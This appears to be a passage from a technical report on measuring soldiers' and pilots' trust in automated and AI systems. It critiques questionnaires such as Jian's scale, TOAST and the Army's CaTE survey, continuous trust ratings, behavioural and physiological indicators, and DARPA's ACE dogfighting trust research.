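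Testers can also measure calibration without knowing how a system will perform in war. They can calculate RAIR, RSR and *d′* as long as someone knows the right answer in each case, as exercise planners do. Planners can add smoke, jamming or decoys and see whether operators' trust falls as the system's performance does. Operators who miss a decline during an exercise are unlikely to notice one in combat. Noticing it shows good resolution, but only for the kinds of failure the planners included.

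Operators should be told which conditions nobody has tested. A crew who know that testers never tried the system against low-flying friendly jets can treat its classification of one as a guess. They still won't know whether to rely on their own judgement instead, because their accuracy under fire is also unknown. The crew of the *Vincennes* wrongly trusted their own judgement over the system's output.

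## Measuring trust by asking users

Since trust is a state of mind, the most direct way to measure it is to ask the user. Interviews give the fullest answers, but testers who want to compare two platoons, or one platoon before and after training, need numbers and usually use a questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires to measure it. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the methods in use, researchers most often write their own scale, typically a single question about how much the person trusts the system. One respondent may take that question to be about accuracy and another about safety, and their answers don't show which they had in mind. Developers of validated questionnaires try to reduce this ambiguity by asking several related questions and checking for patterns in the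 answers.

### Writing the questions

The questionnaire that Scharowski and colleagues tested is the one researchers use most. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it with Air Force funding and presented it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). It appeared in a journal in 2000. They objected that earlier questionnaires reflected researchers' theories of trust, and wanted to start from the words ordinary people associate with trust.

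The researchers first asked seven graduate students of English or linguistics to describe trust and distrust in writing and to sort words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. They dropped irrelevant and ambiguous words, which left 96. Next, 120 people at the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Another 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of the 30 strongest words, such as "love" and "sneaky". A computer grouped the words rated as similar, and the researchers wrote a statement for each of 12 groups. "Sneaky" and "steal" became a statement that the system behaves in an underhanded way. A group that included "honesty", "friendship" and "love" became "The system is reliable".

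Five of the 12 statements express distrust, describing the system as deceptive, underhanded or likely to cause harm, or the user as suspicious or wary of it. The other seven describe the system as dependable, reliable, secure or having integrity, or the user as confident in it, familiar with it or able to trust it. Users rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because the words people rated closest to trust were the ones others rated furthest from distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. Nobody in these studies used a machine, so the finding is about the meanings of words. A pilot can be confident in an autopilot and still be wary of it in icy weather, even though "confident" and "wary" may be opposite in meaning. The weaker correlation that Scharowski and colleagues found is better evidence about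 users, because it came from people rating an AI they had just watched.

The scale has other weaknesses in its construction. George Mason University's database entry *Trust in Automation* (2025) gives it 46 per cent on a checklist of good practice, partly because its developers never defined trust.

### Turning answers into a score

Suppose a soldier gives these answers about a drone:

| Statement | Answer | Answer after reversal |
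|---|---|---|
| The system is reliable | 6 | 6 |
| I am confident in the system | 5 | 5 |
| I am wary of the system | 3 | 5 |

To get a single trust score, the tester reverses the distrust answer by subtracting it from 8, then averages the three numbers in the last column, which gives 5.3. To score trust and distrust separately, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend, the tester does not reverse the distrust answer and reports 5.5 for trust and 3 for distrust.

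Neither version has a natural unit. A trust score of 5.5 out of 7 does not mean that the soldier expects the drone to work 79 per cent of the time, so a tester cannot compare the score with the drone's success rate to judge whether the soldier's trust is calibrated. But the tester can check whether the score falls when the drone performs worse.

### Reliability and factor analysis

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers usually check whether people who agree with one statement also agree with the others, and summarise this with a figure called Cronbach's alpha. If *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them, a common version is

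α = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*].

Twelve questions with an average correlation of 0.5 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, while three questions with the same average correlation have an alpha of 0.75. The longer questionnaire has a higher alpha because careless mistakes on individual questions tend to cancel out. Researchers often treat an alpha above 0.80 as good.

Alpha can be high even when the questions measure different things. A questionnaire with six questions about a robot's accuracy and six about its noise would have an alpha of 0.85 if answers had correlations of 0.7 within each set and zero between the sets. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) relies partly on high alphas to conclude that Jian's 12 questions can serve as a measure of trust in AI, although its analysis found that they fell into two groups.

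Factor analysis can detect such groups. It uses the correlations between all the answers to identify a small number of underlying influences, or factors, that could have produced those correlations. Each question has a "loading" on each factor, which measures how closely the two are connected. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the data to choose the number of factors, while in confirmatory factor analysis they specify the factors beforehand and test how well they fit the data.

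Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, applied exploratory factor analysis to 503 completed copies of Jian's questionnaire. These came from 91 people in six experiments for the Army Research Laboratory, in which people and an autonomous agent looked for targets in a simulated environment. Ratings of the agent as "dependable" and "reliable" had a correlation of 0.90, so the two questions measure almost the same thing. Confidence in the agent had a correlation of only 0.36 with seeing it as free of deception. Two factors, one for trust and one for distrust, accounted for over 71 per cent of the variation in the answers. The statement about familiarity fitted poorly, as one might expect, since a soldier can be familiar with a system and know that it doesn't work.

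### Checking that the score measures trust

Construct validity is harder to establish than reliability because nobody can see a person's trust and compare it with the score. Researchers look for indirect evidence instead. Scores should differ between trustworthy and untrustworthy systems, correlate with other measures of trust, and correlate less strongly with measures of different things.

In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, participants gave an average trust score of 4.57 to a chatbot they watched answer correctly and 2.00 to one that made mistakes, such as calling the sky brown. Any trust questionnaire should detect this difference, but so would one about liking or perceived accuracy. The trust scores also had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on a questionnaire about "situational trust", meaning trust as affected by current circumstances. This supports the claim that both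 questionnaires measure trust, but the correlation is very high for two things that are supposed to be distinct.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports four studies of people who read short descriptions of AI applications. In the first two, with 270 participants each, trust scores and a few other variables explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in people's willingness to use the application. But participants rated their trust and their intentions one after the other, on similar seven-point scales, for systems they had only read about. Much of that result could come from people trying to give consistent answers.

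Jian and colleagues proposed a tougher test in 1998. Researchers would let an automated system get worse while people were using it, and check whether the users both relied on it less and gave it lower trust scores. Military testers could do this in a simulator with the troops who will use the system.

A questionnaire can also lose its validity when researchers change it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI alter the wording of established scales. They also replaced "system" with "AI", but then checked the altered version. Few researchers check their changes, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes easily undermine a validated survey.

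In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that Jian's scale, even in its original wording, skews answers towards positive ratings. This matters most to a tester who wants to know whether trust is high enough to field a system, and less to one who compares scores before and after training, because a constant bias would affect both scores.

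### Schaefer's percentages

Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, published in 2016, was designed to measure people's trust in robots. It has 40 items, and a shorter version has 14. Users estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a certain way, such as dependably or predictably, instead of rating their own feelings. The average of their estimates gives a score from 0 to 100. Schaefer intended people to complete the scale before and after working with a robot, so that researchers could separate what users expected from what they learned.

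Percentages are easier to compare with test results than ratings from 1 to 7 only when the item describes something testers can count. If soldiers expect a robot to follow its route 90 per cent of the time and it does so on 60 of 100 runs, they overestimate the robot. Testers cannot count how often a robot is "dependable" in the same way, and an average over 14 different qualities is not a prediction of any particular test result.

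The items may also repeat one another. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used a 12-item version in an F-16 simulator. For every positively worded item, the answers to the others predicted at least 97 per cent of the variation. They combined these items into a single score. People in their small sample seem to have formed a general impression of the aircraft and repeated it across the items.

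### TOAST

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon on operational testing. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, write that until recently researchers could learn about trust only by watching whether people relied on a system. This overlooks Jian's scale, but military testers did have a specific complaint about the older questionnaires. According to a lecture on TOAST, listed under *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting*, such scales treat fairly simple machines as if they had intentions. Operators disliked this and gave poor answers as a result. A pilot might not take seriously a question about whether an autopilot is underhanded, though the question makes more sense for a chat assistant that can give a false reason for its answer.

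The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine statements. Four concern understanding, such as whether users know what the system can do and where its limits are. Five concern performance, such as whether the system works consistently and helps users reach their goals. TOAST was tested on separate samples of civilians and people with military affiliations. In both samples, the answers formed the two expected factors and predicted scores on related measures. However, having a military affiliation doesn't mean that someone has used the system in the field.

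Understanding a system is also different from trusting it. On the scale from 1 to 7, an operator who understands a drone very well and knows it is bad might answer 7 to each understanding statement and 2 to each performance statement. Another who barely understands the drone but thinks it is excellent might answer 2 and 6. Both would average 4.2 over the nine statements. Reporting the understanding and performance scores separately would show that the first operator needs a better drone and the second needs training. The understanding score would still measure only how well users think they understand the system, so testers should also quiz them on its limits.

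### Choosing a scale

Questionnaire length matters because users have to stop work to respond. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* therefore tested a three-statement version of Jian's scale, covering whether the user is confident in the system, can trust it and finds it reliable. In two studies with about 180 people each, the short version distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted people's intentions about as well as the full scale. Its alpha of 0.97 implies that the three answers were nearly interchangeable. Because it has no statements about distrust, it cannot separate a user with no opinion from one with strong mixed feelings.

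| What the tester wants to know | Scale that fits | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|
| How trust changes over a day of missions | A single rating or the three-statement version | The reasons for the change |
| Whether training changed users' trust | Jian's full scale, with trust and distrust scored separately | Several minutes before and after training |
| Why a unit avoids a system | TOAST, with two scores, plus interviews | A simple ranking of systems |
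| Which of several similar systems users trust most | A scale with one factor | Any detail about what users trust each system to do |

A single score is justified only if a factor analysis supports it, preferably one done with similar users and systems. None of these scales covers everything a soldier might trust a weapon to do. "Dependable" could describe a drone that always reaches its target or one that never hits friendly troops.

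### The Army's survey of soldiers

The Army laboratory working for CaTE, the Pentagon's centre for measuring calibrated trust, wanted questions that would reflect the dangers of battle. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argued that the developers of existing scales had mostly relied on civilians or on young military personnel with little experience of soldiering. They collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. The soldiers worked with lethal drones and armed four-legged robots, and at one event with AI mission-planning software.

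| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Fought two battles on paper without robots, then with the numbers projected for 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled the equipment, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated drone and armed robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks |
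| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or worked with an armed robot (6) |

The events became more realistic over time, and the researchers used the early ones to improve the later ones. For example, they updated the virtual environment to include mistakes that people and machines had made in the exercises. They also recorded focus groups and followed soldiers with cameras. During the mock battles, 11 members of one platoon answered trust questions before and after training, after the platoon's missions and after the company's missions. Asking repeatedly could show whether training or use changed the soldiers' trust, which a single survey at the end could not.

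#### The "battle buddy" comparison

The researchers wrote their own questionnaire with help from experts at West Point, including a major and a sergeant first class. Soldiers could say whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" (a fellow soldier) and explain each answer. The questions covered actions that could get people killed, including staying hidden, avoiding fire on friendly troops, providing covering fire, protecting a flank and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. Depending on the question, soldiers answered on a scale from 1 to 5, chose true or false, or wrote a few words.

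The comparison is close to a squad leader's choice between giving a job to a robot or a soldier. It also avoids the vagueness of asking whether a robot is "reliable". But the answer depends on the buddy as well as the robot, so two soldiers with the same opinion of a robot may answer differently because one has an excellent buddy and the other has a careless one. A soldier may also prefer to send the robot round a corner first because losing it would matter less than losing the buddy. Asking soldiers to rate the robot and the buddy separately for each job would help testers distinguish these reasons, and the written explanations may also help.

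#### The equipment failures

At the live-fire event, Mezzacappa and colleagues divided the 18 drone users into three groups and planned for the groups' drones to perform with different levels of success. This was a good way to learn whether trust follows performance. The exercise ended when all three drones were broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users managed to adjust its aim and complete a round of practice.

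Mezzacappa and colleagues called the broken drones "an important data point" on soldiers' trust, but did not report how the soldiers' answers changed. It would have been reasonable for soldiers to trust the drones less after such failures, and a questionnaire that recorded the drop would have been working properly. But the breakdowns make the groups harder to compare, because soldiers whose drones were supposed to perform well may also have seen them break. Researchers would need to know what each soldier had seen before answering the questionnaire.

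#### The four factors

The researchers ran a factor analysis on the answers from the force-on-force exercise, the engineering event and the virtual environment, and found four factors. The first concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, the second whether it was negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth, which they called "an odd outcome", contained positive questions about trust that had negative loadings. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust. They blamed this partly on confusing questions and on "double-barreled" ones, which ask about two things at once and are hard to answer for a soldier who would answer each part differently.

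The questions about trust were not related to the other questions as they should be if all of them measured trust, so adding up the answers and calling the total "trust" would be unjustified. Finding four factors is not a failure in itself, since soldiers may well judge a weapon's usefulness and its danger separately. Negative loadings are not always a problem either. The direction of a factor is arbitrary, and if all its questions have negative loadings, an analyst can reverse the whole factor without changing the fit.

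The wording may not be the only cause. The three events involved at most 67 soldiers, although some filled in more than one form. A common rule of thumb is ten people per question, so 67 is enough for about six questions. The soldiers also rated different equipment in different settings. A virtual robot cannot hurt anyone, so answers about danger may have varied with the event as well as with the soldier's attitude. Mixing true-or-false questions with five-point ones can also produce factors that reflect the answer format. Mezzacappa and colleagues did not publish the loadings or the number of questions, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is best.

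The result shows that questions written by experienced soldiers still need testing, however realistic they seem. It does not show that the soldiers distrusted the weapons, that trust has four parts, or that soldiers' trust cannot be measured. Mezzacappa and colleagues intended to use what they learned to improve later versions of the questions. To test a later version properly, they would need a new, larger group of soldiers to rate the same system under similar conditions.

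### Ratings during a mission

A questionnaire at the end of a mission gives one trust score for the whole mission. If a drone fails in the fourth minute and recovers in the ninth, the score may reflect the failure, the recovery or both. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues therefore developed the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS), described in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023). Users rate their trust from 1 to 5 while they work and can change the rating at any time with a single key press. A flashing prompt reminds them if they have not done so recently.

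#### The search-and-rescue study

Hartzler and colleagues tried CONS with 28 adults, 11 of whom had served in the military. In a simulation, the participants used four or eight drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Software recommended flight paths and switched between good and poor recommendations every three minutes without telling the participants. Each person flew four 12-minute missions.

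Participants were more likely to accept recommendations without reading them when their latest trust rating was high. This is some evidence that the ratings captured trust, but participants accepted only 23 of the 841 sets of recommendations unread. They rejected 96 unread and read 81 per cent before deciding. In the first three minutes of a mission, average trust was 2.98 with good recommendations and 2.66 with poor ones, a small difference on a five-point scale. The ratings had no meaningful correlation with how well participants did the task.

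Participants often ignored the prompt until a researcher told them to respond. Hartzler and colleagues acknowledged that these reminders could add to the workload. The reminders may also have changed what was measured, because someone repeatedly told to rate their trust may start checking the software more carefully. For field use, the researchers suggested a simpler choice between trust and no trust. That would be quicker but would miss a gradual decline in trust.

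#### The fighter study

Scielzo and Lin put CONS on a tablet in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience commanded four uncrewed aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. The software combined data from the aircraft's sensors and gave a confidence score for whether each of five radar signals was a real target or a decoy. Participants later learned whether they had been right. The researchers gave more weight to trust ratings entered soon after this feedback.

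Average trust was 3.82 in missions that Scielzo and Lin classed as having a good system and 2.37 in those with a bad one. The weighted ratings correlated at 0.59 with the combined score from Schaefer's scale. Scielzo and Lin concluded that first impressions mattered, since trust seemed to follow the system's accuracy early in each mission and did not change significantly when accuracy changed later. If they are right, CONS might show that trust is slow to adjust.

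But the paper gives conflicting accounts of the third and fourth missions. According to its results, the third mission began with three good recommendations and ended with two bad ones, but its experimental design lists all five as bad. Scielzo and Lin counted the third mission as one with a good system, so both the comparison of averages and the conclusion about first impressions depend on which account is correct.

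The evidence on performance is weaker still. CONS had no significant correlation with performance, although the paper's discussion treats the two as related. Scores on Schaefer's scale did correlate with how accurately people identified targets (0.41), but better recommendations would have raised both, so this doesn't show that trust improved accuracy. CONS could still measure trust without correlating with performance, because trusting a bad system makes performance worse. Both studies came largely from CAE USA, a company that works on military training, and CAE paid for the second. Tests by researchers with no stake in the measure would be more convincing.

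### What soldiers can and will report

Even a well-made questionnaire depends on soldiers answering honestly. A retired general led the table-top exercise in the CaTE study, and soldiers in the mock battles gave feedback to developers and decision-makers. Some soldiers may praise a weapon their commander seems to favour, while others may exaggerate its faults to avoid carrying it. Mezzacappa and colleagues did not report a check for either. Having outsiders collect anonymous forms would help, but researchers need to link each soldier's answers over time. Code numbers can do this, though in a platoon of 11 drone users, a soldier's job and rank may be enough to identify them.

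Tired soldiers may also stop reading the questions. One of the experiments that Wright and colleagues reanalysed was designed to give people Jian's 12-statement questionnaire up to 22 times, or 264 answers each. Before their analysis, Wright and colleagues removed forms with the same answer to every statement and forms on which most of the trust and distrust answers matched. Where they had completion times, they also removed forms finished in under six seconds, or half a second per statement.

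The rule about completion times is sensible, but the other two rules could remove honest answers from soldiers who know nothing about a system or have strong mixed feelings about it. Separate scores are most useful for these soldiers, and removing their answers would make trust and distrust look more like opposites than they are. Asking fewer questions would be better than guessing afterwards who was careless.

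Average trust scores from small groups are imprecise. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, individual trust scores for the same AI had a standard deviation of about 1.3. If soldiers vary as much, an average of 4.5 from 11 soldiers has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.6 to 5.4. With four soldiers, the number in the armed-robot group who completed their practice, the interval is about 2.4 to 6.6. Members of a platoon also discuss their equipment, so their answers are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably greater. Recruiting civilians would make the sample larger but might change the result. In the F-16 study, the pilots reported a greater general tendency to trust technology than the novices (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5), though the pilots were also about 17 years older on average.

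Soldiers also cannot reliably judge a drone's failure rate from a small number of flights. If a drone fails on one flight in 100, a soldier who watches 20 flights has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If it fails on one flight in 20, the chance is still 36 per cent. Two soldiers could therefore each see 20 perfect flights and sincerely give the same high rating to drones with very different failure rates. Their ratings could accurately reflect their trust, but testers would still need the drones' own records to find out whether either soldier's trust is deserved.

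## Measuring trust by observing users

Equipment can record what soldiers do with a system and how their bodies react, without asking them any questions. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes nine kinds of behavioural measure, which record actions such as accepting advice or taking over the controls, and four kinds of physiological measure, which record signals such as heart rate. Most interrupt the task very little and can give many readings a minute.

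Inferring a user's trust from a measurement is the hard part. An operator who accepts a drone's suggested route may trust the software, have no time to read the suggestion, or be under orders to follow it. The review calls this an inverse problem because researchers see an effect and have to work out which of several causes produced it.

### Accepting or rejecting advice

Compliance is the share of a system's recommendations or alarms that a user follows. Some measures, such as the switch fraction, include only cases in which the user had first reached a different answer.

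Whether the user looked at the advice before deciding also matters. In the drone simulation by Hartzler and colleagues, participants could accept or reject suggested flight paths with or without viewing them. The researchers took accepting a path unseen as a sign of high trust and rejecting one unseen as a sign of very low trust. They treated decisions made after viewing as judgements about the path itself, since anyone who sees that a path crosses a no-fly zone can reject it without having any opinion of the software.

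Even the unseen rejections had another possible cause. The software planned each path from the drone's position at that moment and did not update it, so if a participant accepted the path later, the drone first had to fly back there. Someone who noticed this could sensibly reject every old suggestion while still believing that the software planned good paths.

Orders can also produce compliance. In the F-16 simulator study by Scielzo and Lin, the rules of engagement required participants to treat any confidence score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. A participant who attacked may have trusted the score or just obeyed the rule. Compliance correlated at 0.48 with scores on Schaefer's trust scale after each mission, but did not correlate significantly with the ratings participants entered during the mission.

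Habit is harder to rule out, because after hundreds of correct labels an analyst may click "accept" without thinking about trust. Testers can insert a few plainly wrong labels into an exercise and count how many the analyst catches. A low count shows that the analyst has stopped checking, but not whether the cause is confidence, habit or tiredness.

### Overriding the system

Researchers record how often users take over from a system that acts by itself, such as an autopilot. They treat taking over as a sign of distrust and leaving the system alone as reliance. John Lee and Neville Moray proposed in 1994 that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. They also thought operators prefer manual control but dislike switching back and forth. A pilot may therefore take over more often after a week of flying practice because the pilot's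 own confidence has grown, even if trust in the autopilot has not changed. Asking users about both trust and self-confidence would help researchers tell which has changed.

The number of overrides also depends on how often there is occasion for one. Slides from a briefing on trust at the FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, describe how developers of self-driving cars sum up their progress in one figure, miles per disengagement. Suppose that a crew overrides a ground robot every 2 kilometres in a town and every 50 kilometres on open roads. Moving the robot from the town to open roads would multiply the distance per override by 25, even if the crew's trust stayed the same. Safety rules on a training range can reduce that distance by forcing a crew to stop a robot they trust.

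A low number of overrides is also ambiguous when the system works well. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody et al., 2022) describes a simulated military escort in which participants could override a machine that fired on approaching enemies. The researchers who ran the simulation interpreted frequent overrides as too little trust and rare ones as too much. That interpretation makes sense only if the machine made mistakes that participants should have corrected, because a user with calibrated trust would rarely override an excellent machine.

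### Time to respond

Response times can indicate trust in opposite ways. A quick decision to accept a system's advice suggests trust, but so does a slow reaction to a failure or alarm, because the user was not watching closely. An operator who accepts a route in two seconds but takes eight to notice the drone straying off it shows signs of trust in both cases, so an average of the two times would be meaningless.

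People also take longer when the problem is difficult, the display is cluttered or they are tired. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* found mixed evidence that trust affects reaction times.

Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust*, analysed data from seven soldiers who operated a simulated armoured vehicle and two armed robotic ones at the Army Research Laboratory. They measured how long each vehicle's crew took to hit an enemy after it came into view. The correlation between this delay and the crew's trust in the automation was only −0.02. However, the study is a poor test of whether the delay reflects trust, because the delay also depended on driving and shooting skill, and each soldier gave only one set of trust ratings per mission.

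### Checking and looking

Users who distrust a system tend to double-check it, so researchers count how often they open the evidence behind its advice. The count also depends on how much time or effort checking takes. Some experimenters add a penalty, such as a 30-second delay for each check, because participants with nothing else to do may check everything. Hartzler and colleagues suspected that this happened in their study, where the workload was fairly low. In a military headquarters, staff may also check because a procedure requires it.

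Eye trackers record a similar behaviour without requiring the user to click. They use a camera to measure how often and how long the user looks at the area of the screen that shows the automation's work. Drivers who trust a self-driving car more tend to look at it less while it drives. The review calls eye tracking the most common physiological measure of trust in automation and recommends it for tasks in which people rely on a machine they can watch.

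However, where users look depends on more than trust. A pilot may look at a drone's display because something on it moved, or look away because a warning light came on elsewhere. If the display also shows the pilot's own position, the pilot has to look at it whether or not they trust the drone. Gaze is therefore most informative about trust when the automation has its own part of the screen and researchers compare moments when the user's other tasks are equally demanding.

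### Handing over tasks

Delegation means giving a machine a task that the user could have done. According to the review, it is a strong sign of trust because the user actively gives up control. But people also delegate tasks they find tedious or difficult, as a study of Army pilots showed.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. On a computer, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications, all at the same time. They could turn on automation for any task, and it was 70 per cent reliable in some trials and 90 per cent reliable in others. Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes and filled in Jian's trust questionnaire after each one.

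| Task | Trials in which aviators delegated it, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 (87%) |
| Tracking | 51 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 (37%) |
| System monitoring | 24 (35%) |

The same people in the same trials delegated some tasks more than twice as often as others. Ranes and colleagues suggest that tracking and resource management encouraged delegation because they need constant attention. A tester who compared delegation in a tracking task with delegation in a communications task could easily mistake the effect of the task for a difference in trust.

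The software also prompted aviators to turn on the automation when their performance on a task dropped. They were more likely to follow the prompts when they reported a higher workload. But they used the automation about as much at 70 per cent reliability as at 90. Five minutes may have been too short to notice the difference, or the automation may have been useful at both levels, since using it more was associated with higher scores.

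### Heart rate, sweat and brain activity

Physiological measures of trust are mostly based on the assumption that working with a machine one distrusts causes stress, which changes the body, so a calmer body should indicate more trust. Stress tends to raise the heart rate and reduce heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats. It also makes people sweat, which electrodes can detect because damp skin conducts electricity better. However, workload, fear and physical effort affect all of these signals, and pleasant excitement also increases sweating. The aviators in the study by Ranes and colleagues had to avoid caffeine for 16 hours beforehand, which few soldiers on operations would do.

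Researchers also measure brain activity to get closer to the attitude itself. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Other methods track blood oxygen with infrared light or a magnetic scanner, though the scanner can't be used in a moving vehicle. Researchers have detected signs of surprise in EEG recordings when people watch automation make a mistake. Surprise depends on what a person expected, so it could reveal trust, but a user who trusts the machine may be just as surprised by an unusually good result.

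The 2021 review therefore recommended brain measures mainly for research into how trust works. It advised against relying on skin conductance or heart rate variability as a main measure until researchers had validated them further.

#### Soldiers in a vehicle simulator

Crowell and colleagues tested the idea on seven soldiers, who wore chest straps, EEG headsets and eye-tracking glasses and completed 17 scenarios of about an hour each over two weeks. The researchers looked for links between about 300 physiological and behavioural variables and the soldiers' answers to three trust questionnaires, one about human teammates and two about the automation.

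Some signals correlated in opposite directions with trust in people and trust in machines. Heart rate variability had a correlation of 0.22 with how trustworthy soldiers found their teammates, but −0.30 with how trustworthy they found the automated systems. Higher variability is usually taken as a sign of calm, which suggests soldiers were calmer when they trusted their teammates more, but tenser when they trusted the machines more. If so, a monitor that used calm as a sign of trust would misjudge trust in machines. Perhaps soldiers valued the machines most in the hardest missions, which were also the most stressful.

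The evidence for this reversal is weak. Crowell and colleagues write that heart rate itself also fell as trust in teammates rose, but their table gives a correlation of 0.04, which is close to zero. The significance figures for heart rate variability correspond to about 80 independent observations, but the observations all came from the same seven people. One soldier with unusual trust ratings and unusual heart readings could have strongly influenced the result.

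A separate analysis compared 287 physiological variables with the answers to 26 questions, a total of 7,462 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about 370 significant results, so the researchers used a much stricter one. No variable was then significantly linked to any answer about teammates, but answers to six of the 18 questions about automation were each linked to at least one variable. Crowell and colleagues call the work exploratory and want larger studies that deliberately raise and lower trust.

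#### Fighter pilots in a metal cockpit

Scielzo and Lin had more trouble collecting data. Participants in their F-16 simulator wore wireless wristbands, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the connection, and the experimenters lost more data through their own errors. This left only the pilots' heart rates to analyse.

The researchers compared heart rates in the 30 seconds before and after pilots learned whether a target was real with heart rates during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but only about a fourteenth of a standard deviation, far too small to show what any one pilot was thinking. It also doesn't show that the pilots' trust had changed, because bombing a decoy may change a pilot's heart rate whether or not the pilot blames the software.

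Two other studies recorded such signals without reporting what they showed about trust. Hartzler and colleagues left out their wristband and eye-tracking results to save space. Ranes and colleagues recorded heartbeats and eye movements to study workload, and argued that most physiological measures suitable for aviators reflect stress more directly than trust.

### DARPA's dogfighting pilots

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used these measures in real aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the programme set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in combat autonomy, using the dogfight, a close-range air battle, as its test. Air Force test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa so the programme could measure how far they trusted an AI to fight while they managed the wider battle (DARPA, 2023).

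*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a live-flight experiment. Nine pilots took part in nine combat situations. In each, an autonomous agent controlled the pilot's aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot did a separate mission-management task. The researchers combined indicators of how pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working, and compared these with the pilots' own trust ratings.

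The task was well chosen because watching the autonomy took pilots' attention away from useful mission work. Real flight also made misplaced trust more dangerous than it would be in a simulator. But Highland and colleagues had yet to work out which readings meant appropriate trust, overtrust or undertrust. A pilot who rarely looked up from the mission task could have been showing any of the three.

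#### A rule for detecting misplaced trust

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, presented a possible way to sort them. Taylor worked for SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of the research on pilots' trust, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. The rule comes from a 2020 paper by Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada and needs three probabilities:

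- *A*, the chance that the autonomy will succeed
- *M*, the chance that the pilot would succeed by flying manually
- *T*, the pilot's own estimate of *A*

The pilot overtrusts the autonomy when *T* > *M* > *A*, and undertrusts it when *T* < *M* < *A*. Suppose the autonomy would win 50 per cent of dogfights and the pilot 60 per cent, but the pilot thinks the autonomy would win 80 per cent. This counts as overtrust under the rule, because the pilot will leave the autonomy in control even though it is the weaker fighter.

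If the autonomy's real chance of winning is 70 per cent, the rule detects nothing, because the pilot overestimates the autonomy but is still right to let it fly. The rule suits a cockpit warning, which should appear only when the pilot should act differently. It suits a trust test less well, because the same pilot may make the wrong choice when jamming lowers the autonomy's chance of winning to 55 per cent.

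The rule also assumes that pilots know their own chances of winning. If this pilot expects to win 90 per cent of dogfights manually, the pilot will take over despite rating the autonomy at 80 per cent. *T* is a belief, but the instruments Taylor lists record heart rate, skin conductance, gaze and takeovers. Researchers need a model to estimate that probability from these signals, and every confound in the signals carries over into the estimate.

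Even *A* was difficult to measure. Taylor's team designed a display of the autonomy's estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, but found the figure hard to compute reliably. Different autonomy programs did not supply equivalent data. The programs also revised their assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display down for people to follow it.

#### From the trainers to real dogfights

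Smith and Schnell, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system intended to direct pilots' attention during live combat manoeuvres. Pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload when they used the system. However, the autonomous agents only appeared to control the aircraft, so the higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated.

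Breaking Defense (2024) reported that by April 2024 the programme had put an AI in control of VISTA, a modified F-16, in real dogfights. Engineers sometimes changed its flight-control software within a day. To judge whether the L-29 pilots trusted the autonomy appropriately, researchers would need the performance record of the autonomy those pilots flew with, rather than VISTA's later successes.

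### When statements and behaviour disagree

Ranes and colleagues found no significant link between the aviators' questionnaire answers and how much they used the automation, how readily they delegated or whether they followed prompts. They call this a "belief-behavior gap" and conclude that questionnaires alone cannot predict use.

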